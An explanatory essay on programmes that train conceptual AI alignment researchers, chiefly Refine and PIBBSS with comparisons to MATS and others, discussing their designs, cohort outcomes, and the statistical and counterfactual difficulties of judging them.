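# Lessons from incubators for conceptual AI alignment research: Refine, PIBBSS and agent-foundations fellowships

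## What conceptual alignment research is and why it is hard to train people for it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend, and that keep doing so once the systems are more capable than those people. Most alignment work is experimental. Researchers train models, test them and study their internal workings. A smaller part, conceptual alignment research, proceeds mainly by argument, definition and mathematics, either to clarify the problem or to propose solutions. Since 2022, several small programmes have tried to train people to do it, with mixed results.

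Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) contrasts conceptual research with applied work, which tests ideas in experiments and adapts existing fields such as machine learning to alignment questions. Shimi, who later ran one of the programmes, thought the field needed both. With only conceptual work, people would have a good abstract understanding of what to do but no means of doing it in time, and with only applied work, they would be able to build models but have no principled idea of what to be careful of. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) defines conceptual research more narrowly, as alignment work that experiments or formal methods can't check. Under this definition, a proof about agents is not conceptual research if a computer can check it, but judging whether the proof's definition of an agent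 fits the AI systems people are worried about is.

The most mathematical branch, agent foundations, studies the nature of agents, goals and optimisation for the sake of alignment. It developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Shimi says was more or less the whole field in 2014. Prosaic alignment assumes that advanced AI will come from roughly today's machine-learning methods, so it studies current neural networks.

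In the comments under the 2021 essay, Shimi and Rob Bensinger of MIRI took up the old dispute over whether that assumption makes agent foundations a waste of time. Shimi reported the common doubts: the mathematics may be unattainable, there may be no time to finish it, and aligning neural networks is what matters if they reach human-level intelligence first. Bensinger replied that MIRI had never meant to solve all of philosophy. Its researchers had tried to sketch how to aim an AI at a target and had immediately run into basic confusions about self-reference and counterfactuals. Bensinger argued that people confused about decision-making are badly placed to find AI designs they can align, just as someone confused about whether chess is computable is badly placed to design a good chess program. Bensinger agreed that there might not be enough time, a concern that had already led MIRI to put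 effort into other problems.

One question in conceptual alignment research is whether an AI system that can reach many different goals must contain a model of its world. If so, overseers could in principle extract the model and see what the system predicts its actions will bring about. Experiments on particular systems cannot settle this, since the claim covers every possible system, but an argument might. In one such argument, an observer has the system take some action *n* times and lets it choose between two goals, getting a certain result at most *k* times or getting it more than *k* times. A competent system pursues whichever is more likely. By varying *k* and watching where the choice switches, the observer can infer the probability that the system in effect assigns to the result. Repeating this for enough actions and results recovers a model of the world from behaviour alone. *Upcoming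 Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* records that Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow of the Dovetail programme in agent foundations, worked on extending results of this type to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

In 2022 Nora Ammann, an organiser of the PIBBSS fellowship, sorted the products of conceptual research into four kinds. The first is a clearer account of the things the problem is about, such as intelligence, agency and values; the world-model question belongs here. The second is the identification of risk scenarios, the particular ways advanced AI could cause disaster and the mechanisms behind them. The third is a description of the behaviour researchers want from a system. This sometimes means studying human values, though a property like truthfulness makes sense without any theory of what humans value. The fourth is formalised strategies, full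 proposals for building powerful AI safely, which draw on the other three. Someone writing a proposal may also find that its notion of agency is inadequate and have to go back to definitions.

Only a full proposal looks like a solution, and Ammann noted that this can discourage people working on anything else. It is also awkward for anyone running a three-month programme, because a participant may do good work and finish with only a better definition.

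### Why training is hard

Trainees in experimental machine learning find out from their experiments when they are wrong. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, described a typical project as forming a hypothesis, training a small model and analysing what happens, which often produces a coherent paper within three months even if the hypothesis was wrong. Altair found that agent foundations research seems to take longer than three months to produce anything useful that can be communicated.

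Conceptual researchers get no such quick signal that an idea is bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues describe much of alignment research as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically. They are worried about handing the research over to AI agents, but human trainees face the same difficulty. A footnote in the paper includes assessing research directions among these tasks, and a programme for independent researchers has to teach people to pick a direction. If experienced people systematically misjudge directions, a mentor's approval or dismissal is weak evidence of whether a direction is good.

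Mentorship is scarce in the field, and this was the main reason PIBBSS considered running parts of its programme without mentors after its 2022 fellowship. The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar held in 2026, also described mentorship as scarce and had participants teach one another. The supply of mentors grows slowly, too. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) distinguishes "Iterators", who contribute within an established paradigm, from "Connectors", who are strong conceptual thinkers. Iterators are comparatively easy to find and train, while Connectors need extensive study and debate, and long immersion in the field's arguments.

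Shimi pointed out in 2021 that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never publish conceptual alignment work, so people who do it miss out on peer review and on the jobs that follow from publication. Applied researchers have both, and universities teach the skills they use. Newcomers to conceptual work can post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, or ask established researchers directly, which is hard if they don't know any. Some newcomers never get that far. Shimi recalled once believing, because of MIRI's work, that contributing at all required very advanced mathematics, and had met others with the same impression.

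AFFINE's organisers also complain that most programmes want results within months. In an unsettled field, they argue, the only predictable way to get results that fast is to accept somebody's framing of the problem too early and work within it. The organisers told their own thirty participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants did not believe this and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted.

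### Three programme designs

The most common design is apprenticeship, in which each participant works on an established researcher's agenda. The largest example is MATS, formerly SERI MATS and for some years the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. It had 63 scholars and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24. By 2026 it was offering a funded ten-week fellowship three times a year, mainly in Berkeley and London, and a single cohort had about 120 fellows. Most of them do not do conceptual work; theory was one of five tracks in the summer 2026 round. AI Safety Camp has been similar but smaller, with a project lead taking on a team for about three months. Altair, who led a project there, felt that the team spent most of the time getting up to speed.

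Apprentices learn their mentor's way of seeing the problem. In a 2024 MATS survey, one alumnus said the most valuable part of the programme was rapidly absorbing experienced researchers' models of the world. Shimi objects to this process because people who learn a mentor's view of the problem find it hard to come up with a different approach.

Participants in a research incubator develop their own research bets, ideas promising enough to try for some months, rather than joining an existing agenda. A generalist mentor criticises their ideas without steering them toward one approach. Shimi's Refine followed this design. It needs few specialist mentors, but it is demanding for participants, who must generate ideas from the start, and for the mentor, who must be useful on any of them.

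PIBBSS instead recruited people who already had research training in fields such as biology, neuroscience and philosophy, hoping that researchers in those fields understood things about intelligent behaviour that alignment researchers did not. But these fellows have to learn about AI risk from near the beginning, and many also have to meet the demands of an academic career.

The designs overlap in practice. PIBBSS pairs its fellows with alignment mentors, and MATS has lately added an incubator of its own. The main programmes, in order:

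- Winter 2021–22: MATS runs its first cohort.
- June to September 2022: PIBBSS holds its first fellowship, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors.
- August to October 2022: Refine runs its pilot, with five participants, at the alignment company Conjecture.
- From late 2024: Dovetail takes on four fellows for three months, then extends the fellowship by four more. Another cohort is at work by November 2025.
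- 2026: AFFINE holds its first seminar.
- April to August 2026: Iliad, which selects for strength in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, schedules a taught course in London and then a three-month fellowship.
- August 2026: MATS opens applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, with a track for experienced researchers founding new agendas or organisations.
- Autumn 2026: Iliad adds three fellowship cohorts to the one due to start in September, all to begin before the end of the year.

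### Four ways to judge a programme

Organisers usually begin with participant satisfaction, which is nearly always high. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that all five participants said they would highly recommend the programme. AFFINE's participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 on the same question. Such scores can reveal a badly run programme and give some indication of whether people found the time well spent. They cannot distinguish a programme that produced researchers from one that participants merely enjoyed, and because nearly every programme scores well, they hardly help in choosing between designs. AFFINE's own organisers prefaced their scores by telling readers that the numbers do not matter.

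Written output is easier to count, and outsiders can at least read and criticise it. Refine's participants put about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and 68% of the alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. But a count of texts doesn't measure the quality of the ideas, and it depends on publishing habits. PIBBSS suspected that academic incentives pushed its fellows toward papers, which take longer than forum posts, so that little appeared during the fellowship. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an analysis of its own selection process, treats publication as a narrow outcome that also depends on mentor fit, the project and later opportunities.

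Career changes matter more for a field that is short of people. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. This shows that people stayed, but not that they are doing conceptual research, which few employers hire for, or doing it well. "Independently" can describe a funded researcher whose work is going well or someone between jobs.

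New research agendas are the outcome closest to an incubator's purpose. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods meant to guide years of work, and Refine's stated target was people with radically different agendas. Shimi scored the cohort zero out of five by that standard. The standard is hard to apply because such agendas are rare and slow to mature, and someone has to judge what counts as radically different. Small cohorts also make the results hard to interpret. If an excellent programme gave each participant a one-in-ten chance of founding a new agenda, a cohort of five would still produce none 59% of the time, so a zero rules out little besides a very high success rate.

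A further weakness of all four measures is that they don't show counterfactual impact, the difference a programme made compared with what its participants would have done without it. Organisers mostly estimate this by asking the participants. In the MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a generous category because "possibly" is such a weak claim. In a 2026 analysis of a later survey, MATS warned that the answers came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, that their views on what the programme had done for them were "not a controlled estimate", and that readers should treat the results as an upper bound.

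Non-response alone makes the share of alumni doing alignment work very uncertain. The 72 people who answered in 2024 were 46% of the alumni, and 78% of them were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey isn't enough to determine where in that range the true share lies.

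Selection is the deeper problem. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, so the people it admits would probably have done well anyway. PIBBSS has a better case. It claimed significant counterfactual impact on 12 of its 20 fellows because many of them had had little or no contact with AI risk, and such people are less likely to have entered alignment research on their own. But the estimate is the organisers' own, and they conceded that it was too early to tell who would stay.

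A large programme could follow the applicants it narrowly rejected and compare them with those it accepted. The conceptual programmes are mostly too small for this. Dovetail accepted three of its 14 applicants, and Altair rejected some of the others because they were too advanced in mathematics or in their careers to benefit, so the rejected applicants' later work wouldn't show what the fellows would have done without the programme.

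The remaining evidence is the organisers' own accounts, and organisers often need money for the next round. PIBBSS was applying for funds to run its fellowship again when it published its review, and MATS ended its alumni report by asking for donations. Shimi had already decided not to plan another cohort of Refine, so he had less to gain from a flattering account, and he judged the pilot a failure by its original target. Such an admission deserves more weight than a high recommendation score.

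## Refine: an incubator for researchers with their own agendas

Shimi started Refine because he thought alignment needed many more people working on it from many more angles. He made the case in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (July 2022), shortly before the first cohort began. He thought none of the existing approaches was a full solution, but expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", wrong answers that other researchers can build on. He also read the history of science as showing that hard discoveries usually come from many people's partial attempts, and seldom from one genius who sees through the irrelevant details. Each attempt turns up a little evidence, and somebody may eventually put the pieces together.

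Shimi blamed the lack of variety partly on mentors. Nearly every programme for conceptual researchers relied on established researchers to teach newcomers, who absorbed their teachers' assumptions about the problem. For instance, someone who first learns about alignment as a question of how to supervise a neural network during training will tend to look for better supervision and may never ask whether training is the right place to intervene. Shimi compared MATS to an accelerated PhD for this reason. He made a similar complaint about AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that he thought reflected Richard Ngo's view of the problem.

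False beliefs about entry requirements also put people off. Newcomers thought they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi answered that the field had more breadth than depth, so a few key ideas mattered more than complete coverage. Much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy, and people could pick up whatever machine learning they needed. Those who started on their own struggled to get feedback, since the Alignment Forum gave little even to established researchers. Without feedback, they found it hard to stay motivated or to tell whether their work was relevant.

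Shimi argued all this from experience and gave no figures. Only the complaint about mentors is a reason to choose an incubator over an ordinary apprenticeship. An apprenticeship also provides feedback, and any mentor can tell an applicant that advanced mathematics is optional. But if Shimi is right, an apprenticeship can't easily produce people who see the problem differently from their mentors.

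### Three months with a generalist mentor

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the pilot. Conjecture ran it, first in France and then at its London offices, and gave participants a stipend, travel and housing. Shimi selected first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to strange and different ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four were from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

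Before the program began, participants read five posts with different views of alignment, by Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. The first week covered the history and philosophy of science, including how mistakes contribute to progress. The second covered the epistemology of alignment, or what researchers can know about the problem and how.

For the remaining ten weeks, participants repeated the same cycle. Each participant explored an idea, then discussed with Shimi what it assumed, where it failed and what was interesting about it even if it was wrong. Together they declared the idea open or closed. If it was open, the participant went back to work on the questions the discussion had raised. They closed an idea if it was irrelevant or not a priority, or if they saw no way to improve or extend it. The participant then wrote it up and started on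 something else.

Suppose a participant proposed borrowing safety margins from bridge engineering. Discussion might show that engineers know roughly what loads a bridge will carry, whereas nobody knows the equivalent for an AI system more capable than its designers. The participant could then ask what a margin would mean without known loads, or write up the failure and drop the idea. Either way, other researchers would have something to read.

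Shimi was the only mentor, and he worked as a generalist. During the three months, he tried to help participants without judging them, because he thought constant assessment wears people down when their work may show no results for years. He meant to evaluate them only when he selected them and again in the postmortem.

Five established researchers (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Hubinger and Wentworth) agreed to assess the work of at least a few participants at the end and say whether it excited them.

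This design did not fully avoid the problem Shimi had described. Participants began with two weeks of his ideas about how research progresses, which he wanted to bias them toward what he considered the core questions. Two of the five evaluators had also written posts on the reading list. Established researchers can recognise a serious argument from outside their own agenda, but they are most likely to misjudge work that departs radically from their view of the problem, which is the kind of work Refine was looking for.

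### Zero out of five

Shimi described the outcomes, without naming the participants, in a postmortem that Conjecture published on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the cohort finished. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, neither of them radically different from established approaches. One was still building a bet. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the field grow rather than doing its research), and the last felt they needed more skills before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this 0 out of 5 against the target of researchers with radically different agendas.

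This strict score counts an unfinished bet as a failure. If the target had been research bets of any kind, two participants would have met it and a third might have.

The cohort wrote roughly 25 forum posts, some of which excited Shimi. Bloom's *Refine* (2022), the Alignment Forum's index of posts on the programme, includes one by Bricman on tying the internal representations of AI systems to human ones. In another, Chin Ze Shen asks what would follow from treating AI safety as a technical engineering safety problem. Shimi reported that all five participants had become more productive and had met many researchers. In the exit survey, they all recommended the programme and said it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. In *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, Conjecture judged that Refine had worked better as field-building than as research. Most participants had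 told the company that the main benefit was immersion in the field and a better understanding of what makes alignment hard.

Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep model of the problem by the end. He conceded in a footnote to the Conjecture postmortem that other feedback was negative, and that some participants had already been working in alignment. He gave extra weight to the praise because the field is generally so negative. That is reasonable if the researchers who gave the praise are usually harsh, but Shimi did not report how many researchers gave praise or criticism, or what each of the five evaluators concluded. It is also hard to tell how much the participants learned at Refine, because the praise was for what they understood at the end, and four of the five participants had already thought a good deal about alignment before they arrived.

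The score is weak evidence about the design. If each of the five participants independently has a probability *p* of founding a radically new agenda, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)⁵.

| True success rate | Chance that a cohort of five scores zero |
|---|---|
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 45% | 5% |

Even a programme with a very high success rate of 45% would have no successes in a cohort of five about one time in twenty. By the usual 5% standard in statistics, the pilot therefore rules out only success rates above about 45%. Ruling out a 10% rate would take 29 participants without a single success, or about six cohorts of this size. The participants were also not really independent. They came through similar channels and had the same mentor, so any fault in the recruitment or mentoring would have affected all five, which makes zero successes even less surprising.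 Shimi's low opinion of the pilot has to rest on what he saw while running it, which is better evidence than the count.

Shimi also scored the cohort within weeks, but a research agenda takes years to develop. Gietelink Oldenziel was still active in conceptual research three years later. In December 2025, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications to a five-day Iliad conference on the mathematics of agency, for about 35 people, in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. MATS also lists Gietelink Oldenziel among the advisers who helped it choose mentors for summer 2025. This work is a lasting contribution to the field, though not in itself a new agenda. It is unclear how much Refine contributed to it, because Shimi did not say which participants were already working in alignment when they joined.

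### What Shimi would have changed

Shimi blamed the failure on a lack of optimisation, meaning he had never pushed the programme hard enough toward its stated target. He had advertised on websites, Slack groups and Discord servers used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The people this attracted were of various nationalities but alike in many other ways, and it was never going to bring in a linguist or a sociologist. Finding one would have taken deliberate outreach, and even PIBBSS, which recruited more widely, had trouble recruiting from the social sciences.

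He would also have selected harder for four traits:

- wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible
- tolerating the emotional and material difficulties of independent research
- generating one's own ideas
- making mistakes and learning from them

Most participants did well on these, but everyone needed to improve on at least one. The original criteria covered resourcefulness and unusual ideas but gave little indication of whether somebody could live with an uncertain income and no colleagues.

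The last fault was in the teaching. Shimi thought participants needed a "gears-level" model of alignment early on, meaning one detailed enough to show how the parts of the problem fit together. They did acquire one eventually, but until then he spent much of his mentoring time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment. Much of the programme had focused on his own epistemological ideas and on feedback. He now wanted it to open with explicit exercises, an effort to poke as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment, and a quick tour of the state of the art.

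These remedies conflict with each other. A sociologist who has barely heard of alignment is unlikely to want to start on it at once as an independent researcher, so wider recruitment makes the first of the four traits harder to find. A tour of the state of the art would also expose participants to other people's framings, which Shimi had wanted to keep from shaping them. He could answer that people who have found flaws in five framings are less likely to become attached to any one of them than an apprentice who has learned only one. That seems plausible, but the tour would still make Refine more like a course. There was no second cohort, so nobody knows whether the changes would work.

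### Doubts about the goal

In July 2022 Conjecture planned to repeat and expand Refine if it produced exciting research. By November Shimi doubted that creating conceptual researchers with their own agendas was the right goal, even for a programme that could achieve it. He now thought the hard part of alignment was finding out what concretely needs to be done and who would be best at doing it. A programme that trains researchers leaves those questions to the people it trains. This can be sensible if there is plenty of time, since each generation of researchers can train the next. If time is short, Shimi thought it made sense only for someone with no ideas of their own about how to tackle the problem. He did have a plan, which his epistemology team at Conjecture was pursuing, and he thought he was doing a worse job of field-building than most field-builders he knew.

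Most of this concerns Shimi's own situation. By his reasoning, a good organiser with no plan for solving alignment might still do well to run an incubator. The argument also fits poorly with the one he had made in July. If hard discoveries come from many partial attempts, one team at one company is a narrow bet, however promising its approach. Five new researchers are a broader bet only if their approaches differ, and the two who had settled on research bets had stayed close to established approaches.

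### The dispute over originality

Shimi's other reason for stopping was that MATS was training conceptual researchers so well. A commenter on the postmortem questioned whether MATS could replace Refine, because MATS matched every participant with a mentor, did not emphasise radically new agendas, and recruited almost entirely from the effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety communities. The commenter asked whether closing Refine had left a gap that somebody should fill.

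Shimi thought the gap was small. He had shared his ideas about productive mistakes and the untidy history of science with the MATS organisers, and his impression was that they had begun to give participants a broader view of the field alongside their mentor's. The only thing he did not expect MATS to cover was outreach to very different kinds of people, which he thought PIBBSS might manage. He added that when he conceived Refine, people outside America had no in-person programme to join, and no programme spent much time on conceptual alignment. Another commenter, who had taken part in the first round of MATS, remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds, which suggests that MATS had been moving away from Refine's design. Conjecture nevertheless became a MATS partner, and Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records a grant of $245,000 for the company's collaboration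 on the programme.

In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), Roman Leventov argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, because the field has no settled paradigm and they usually can't rely on the quick experiments that companies run. University students are supposed to learn this from their advisers over several years. MATS participants had only a few months, so Leventov wanted the program to teach it directly in its seminars, which barely covered it at the time.

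Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that the program already aimed for breadth, depth and originality. It had held workshops on research strategy and planned others on originality.

Leventov quoted Shimi's call for far more conceptual approaches and disagreed, arguing that with limited resources and little time, the best number to develop was probably five to seven, or even fewer. Leventov expected a handful of existing approaches, used together, to cover nearly all the complexity of human values, and saw no glaring gap that only a completely new idea could fill. Kidd answered that MATS did not endorse "maximizing originality" and wanted originality combined with broad knowledge and technical depth. Kidd personally thought there was some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms.

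Leventov and Shimi disagree about whether the existing approaches share a blind spot. A few approaches together may be enough if each fails in a different place, but seven that all depend on the same false assumption are little safer than one. Leventov's figure is also for how many approaches the field should develop, not how many it should try. If one new agenda in ten proved worth developing, finding five good ones would take about fifty attempts. Shimi's case for variety therefore holds even if Leventov is right about the final number, provided that the early attempts are cheap, as a three-month programme for five people is.

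### Did MATS fill the gap?

By its own figures, MATS has brought many people into the field. Kidd has said that 80% of those who took part before 2025 work on AI safety. MATS now says that 75% of those who took part before 2026 work in what it describes as alignment, transparency and security. The two figures cover different groups, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people stay.

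These numbers don't separate conceptual researchers from the rest, but the programme's tracks give a rough idea of their share. In winter 2024–25, MATS placed 10 of its 77 scholars (13%) and 6 of its 38 mentors in its "agency" track. The track covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and ways for AI systems to learn values, only some of which is conceptual work. Some scholars in other tracks may have done conceptual work too. One of the 12 advisers who rated prospective mentors for that round worked on agent foundations.

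The proportion looks no higher in the next cohort. MATS (2025) lists nine single-author research posters under "agency", from a summer cohort of 98. One proposed mathematical foundations for a theory of agency that would apply at every scale. At least three others were experiments on language models, including one that measured how models negotiate with weaker opponents.

In 2026 MATS had a separate Theory track, which it described much as Shimi might have, saying that some of the hardest alignment questions may not yield to experiments and that working out the right formalisation is part of the job. Fellows still join a stream built around a mentor's agenda, though they have some freedom within it. In the agent-foundations stream, the mentor and fellows discuss their interests and settle on a topic by the second week. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that runs another stream,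 chooses projects partly by its own research goals. One stream is closer to an incubator because it asks applicants for their own proposals and looks for "new and missing approaches", although its subjects are collective intelligence, foresight and the accountability of AI agents.

An apprenticeship can still lead to original work later. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations, according to MATS. Many of these organisations don't have a new conceptual agenda, but Timaeus arguably does. It applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to alignment, and the Theory track now has a stream on the subject. MATS also gives people longer than Refine did. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months to develop independent research, and about 80% of recent applicants were successful.

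But MATS has had little reason to specialise in such people. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described its strategy as a broad portfolio with a few moonshots. According to the interview's introduction, employers have mostly wanted Iterators, who develop existing agendas, rather than Connectors, who define new ones. This was beginning to change as AI coding agents made the engineering easier.

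MATS has therefore taken over much of Refine's role in bringing people into the field, but it has done less to help newcomers develop their own agendas from the start. Its new Residency has a track for founding agendas, but it is for experienced researchers. AFFINE's organisers evidently still saw a gap for newcomers in 2026, since they built their seminar around "frame-finding", the search for new ways of seeing the alignment problem.

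## PIBBSS: bringing researchers from other sciences into alignment

Shimi had hoped that PIBBSS would reach the kinds of people Refine missed. The name stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisers recruit people who already study intelligent behaviour outside computers, for instance in brains, ant colonies or legal systems. Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it from 2021, expected these fields to supply ideas and researchers that alignment lacked.

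Researchers cannot experiment on an AI system far more capable than its designers until one exists, so they need stand-ins. In a comment under Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, described the founding idea as the view that existing intelligent systems can serve as proxies for future ones. *Retrospective*, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić's review of the 2023 fellowship, gives an example. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, wanted to know whether groups of language models could develop abilities that no single model has.

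Such analogies can mislead. Natural selection shaped army ants to hunt together, and language models have no such history. The organisers wanted fellows to look for these differences and were sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In June 2022, the month the first fellowship began, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized a related idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022), that funders could pay famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each and get great alignment work. He argued that such people usually come from fields where it is quickly obvious whether a result is good, which is how their genius was recognized, and that they might do much worse in a field without that check. They had also chosen work in which their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. Yudkowsky also thinks the mental traits that alignment requires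 are rare, so any particular genius probably lacks them.

Yudkowsky added that these recruits could not tell good alignment work from bad, and neither could the people funding them. He was somewhat more hopeful about promising large payments for good work after somebody had produced it. He conceded that very talented people have better odds than a random person of making a core contribution, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read in the subject.

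PIBBSS is a much cheaper bet than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. It paid its first fellows $3,000 a month, and a quarter of them came from philosophy, where feedback is slow. The rarity of the right traits is as much a problem for Refine and MATS as for PIBBSS, and if nobody knows how to recognise those traits in advance, trying out many people for three months is a sensible response. Yudkowsky's point about evaluation is harder to answer, because most of the evidence that PIBBSS works comes from its organisers and mentors, whose approval is weak evidence if he is right.

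### The first cohort

PIBBSS received 121 applications in 2022. It gave work tasks to about 60 applicants, interviewed about 40 and ended up with 20 fellows. Six fellows had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, ten knew of the subject but not its technical debates, and only four had any technical exposure. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the twelve-week programme began, and met at two retreats, near Oxford and Prague.

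The organisers estimated that at least 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress on promising research, and that at least 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. The second figure is less impressive because sixteen fellows arrived without technical exposure and then spent over four months on the subject, so most were almost bound to gain some. The fellowship also led to three to five long-term collaborations, which are better evidence of lasting interest.

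Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those said it was better. Some had made progress in their own thinking because a fellow brought a new perspective. This is encouraging because mentors are scarce, though people who agree to mentor scientists from other fields are probably more open to the idea than most alignment researchers.

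Results varied a good deal by subject. The organisers sorted the projects into six areas:

| Area | Fellows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | about 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | about 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | about 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | about 5 | 5 |
| Ethics of current machine learning | 2 | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 |

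Projects in the first three areas progressed most consistently, and the organisers judged that about half of them had gained research momentum. Fellows struggled most with the foundations of prosaic alignment.

The organisers attributed this to some fields already sharing a vocabulary with alignment. Decision theorists and agent-foundations researchers ask similar questions, so a fellow from decision theory needed only a little guidance toward the versions that matter for AI. An evolutionary biologist trying to explain something about neural networks has to build the vocabulary first. Biologists know what genes, organisms and populations are, but it is unclear what, if anything, corresponds to each of them when training adjusts a single network. Without a good account of these correspondences, an insight from biology is only a suggestive comparison.

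Mentors were noticeably less excited about these prosaic projects after seeing the results. Most of the successful projects came from fellows who already knew some machine learning, and the organisers admitted that they had not taught the others enough. This partly supports Yudkowsky's view, since ability in one field did not carry over by itself. But the less successful fellows seem to have lacked ordinary technical knowledge, which people can learn, rather than some rare trait.

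The organisers acknowledged that conceptual work of this kind helps alignment only indirectly, mainly by helping people anticipate how AI systems will behave and by informing later research. If a fellow's question transfers to alignment with little change, there is also a fair chance that someone in the fellow's own field would have worked on it anyway.

### Academic incentives and missing links

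A fellow who needs an academic job in neuroscience gets credit for a paper in a neuroscience journal and little or none for a post on the Alignment Forum. Such career pressures can reduce the time fellows spend on the programme and influence which topics they choose. The organisers also suspected that these pressures slowed publication, so that other alignment researchers had to wait longer to read and criticise fellows' ideas.

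They planned to encourage intermediate write-ups and to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. The second remedy is awkward for PIBBSS because applicants who are free of academic pressure tend to have left academia or never entered it, and the programme exists largely to attract people who are still there.

The delay also made the organisers' claims hard to check. Their review highlighted work on how brains shape their own rewards, on goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system, and on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI. A reader asked in the comments why the review didn't link to any of this work.

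The organisers replied that they had written the review for people running similar programmes and had not meant to evaluate individual projects. Much of the work was unpublished. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, and others were continuing their projects or checking whether publication might be harmful. Some projects were mainly meant to inform a mentor's research. One of the two teams working on dynamical systems had posted updates on the Alignment Forum. The organisers offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation privately with anyone assessing the programme.

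These are good reasons for any single project to stay private, but together they left outsiders unable to check the estimate that 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's doubts about the field's judgement would have had no reason to change their mind.

### Reports, a residency and a symposium

Ammann and Nešić ran the 2023 fellowship with 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and made several changes to produce more finished work. Each fellow submitted reports at the start, middle and end, covering the research goal, the plan, how the work might reduce AI risk, and the progress so far. The reports also included a "pre-mortem", an account written in advance of how the project might fail. For the second half of the programme, everyone lived and worked in Prague for six weeks. The programme ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

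The fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average. Most were near the end of a PhD or already postdocs. In 2022, people with little research experience had found the programme harder and needed more structure. PIBBSS was finding that seniority helped, at least with completing a project in three months, whereas Yudkowsky had put his limited hope in people still in their twenties.

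A handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers allowed this only if they were excited about the proposed research and had enough evidence that the person could work independently. They thought it went well and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors. But because it was reserved for people who needed little supervision, it doesn't offer much to newcomers who can't find a mentor. Refine, by contrast, gave every participant the same generalist mentor.

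Ammann and Nešić listed every project this time, and all but one fellow had submitted written work, so outsiders could now judge much of the research themselves.

Martín Soto's project was in decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, instead of deciding afresh after each observation. Soto looked for an algorithm that would extend this to facts the agent learns by reasoning, such as the answer to a long calculation. The algorithm had many of the properties Soto wanted but lacked some important ones. Soto also worked out which of these properties conflict, so other researchers can avoid looking for impossible combinations.

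A mentor also reported learning a new theorem from a fellow. Roughly, the fellow proved that an agent has no reason to rewrite its own way of making decisions if and only if it can be relied on to carry out its own plans.

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, published a paper on using liability to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. A company has too little reason to prevent a disaster so large that it could never pay for the damage. Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves negligence, together with punitive damages that make companies account for uninsurable risks. Legal scholarship was clearly useful here, but the paper is about governing AI developers and is not conceptual alignment research.

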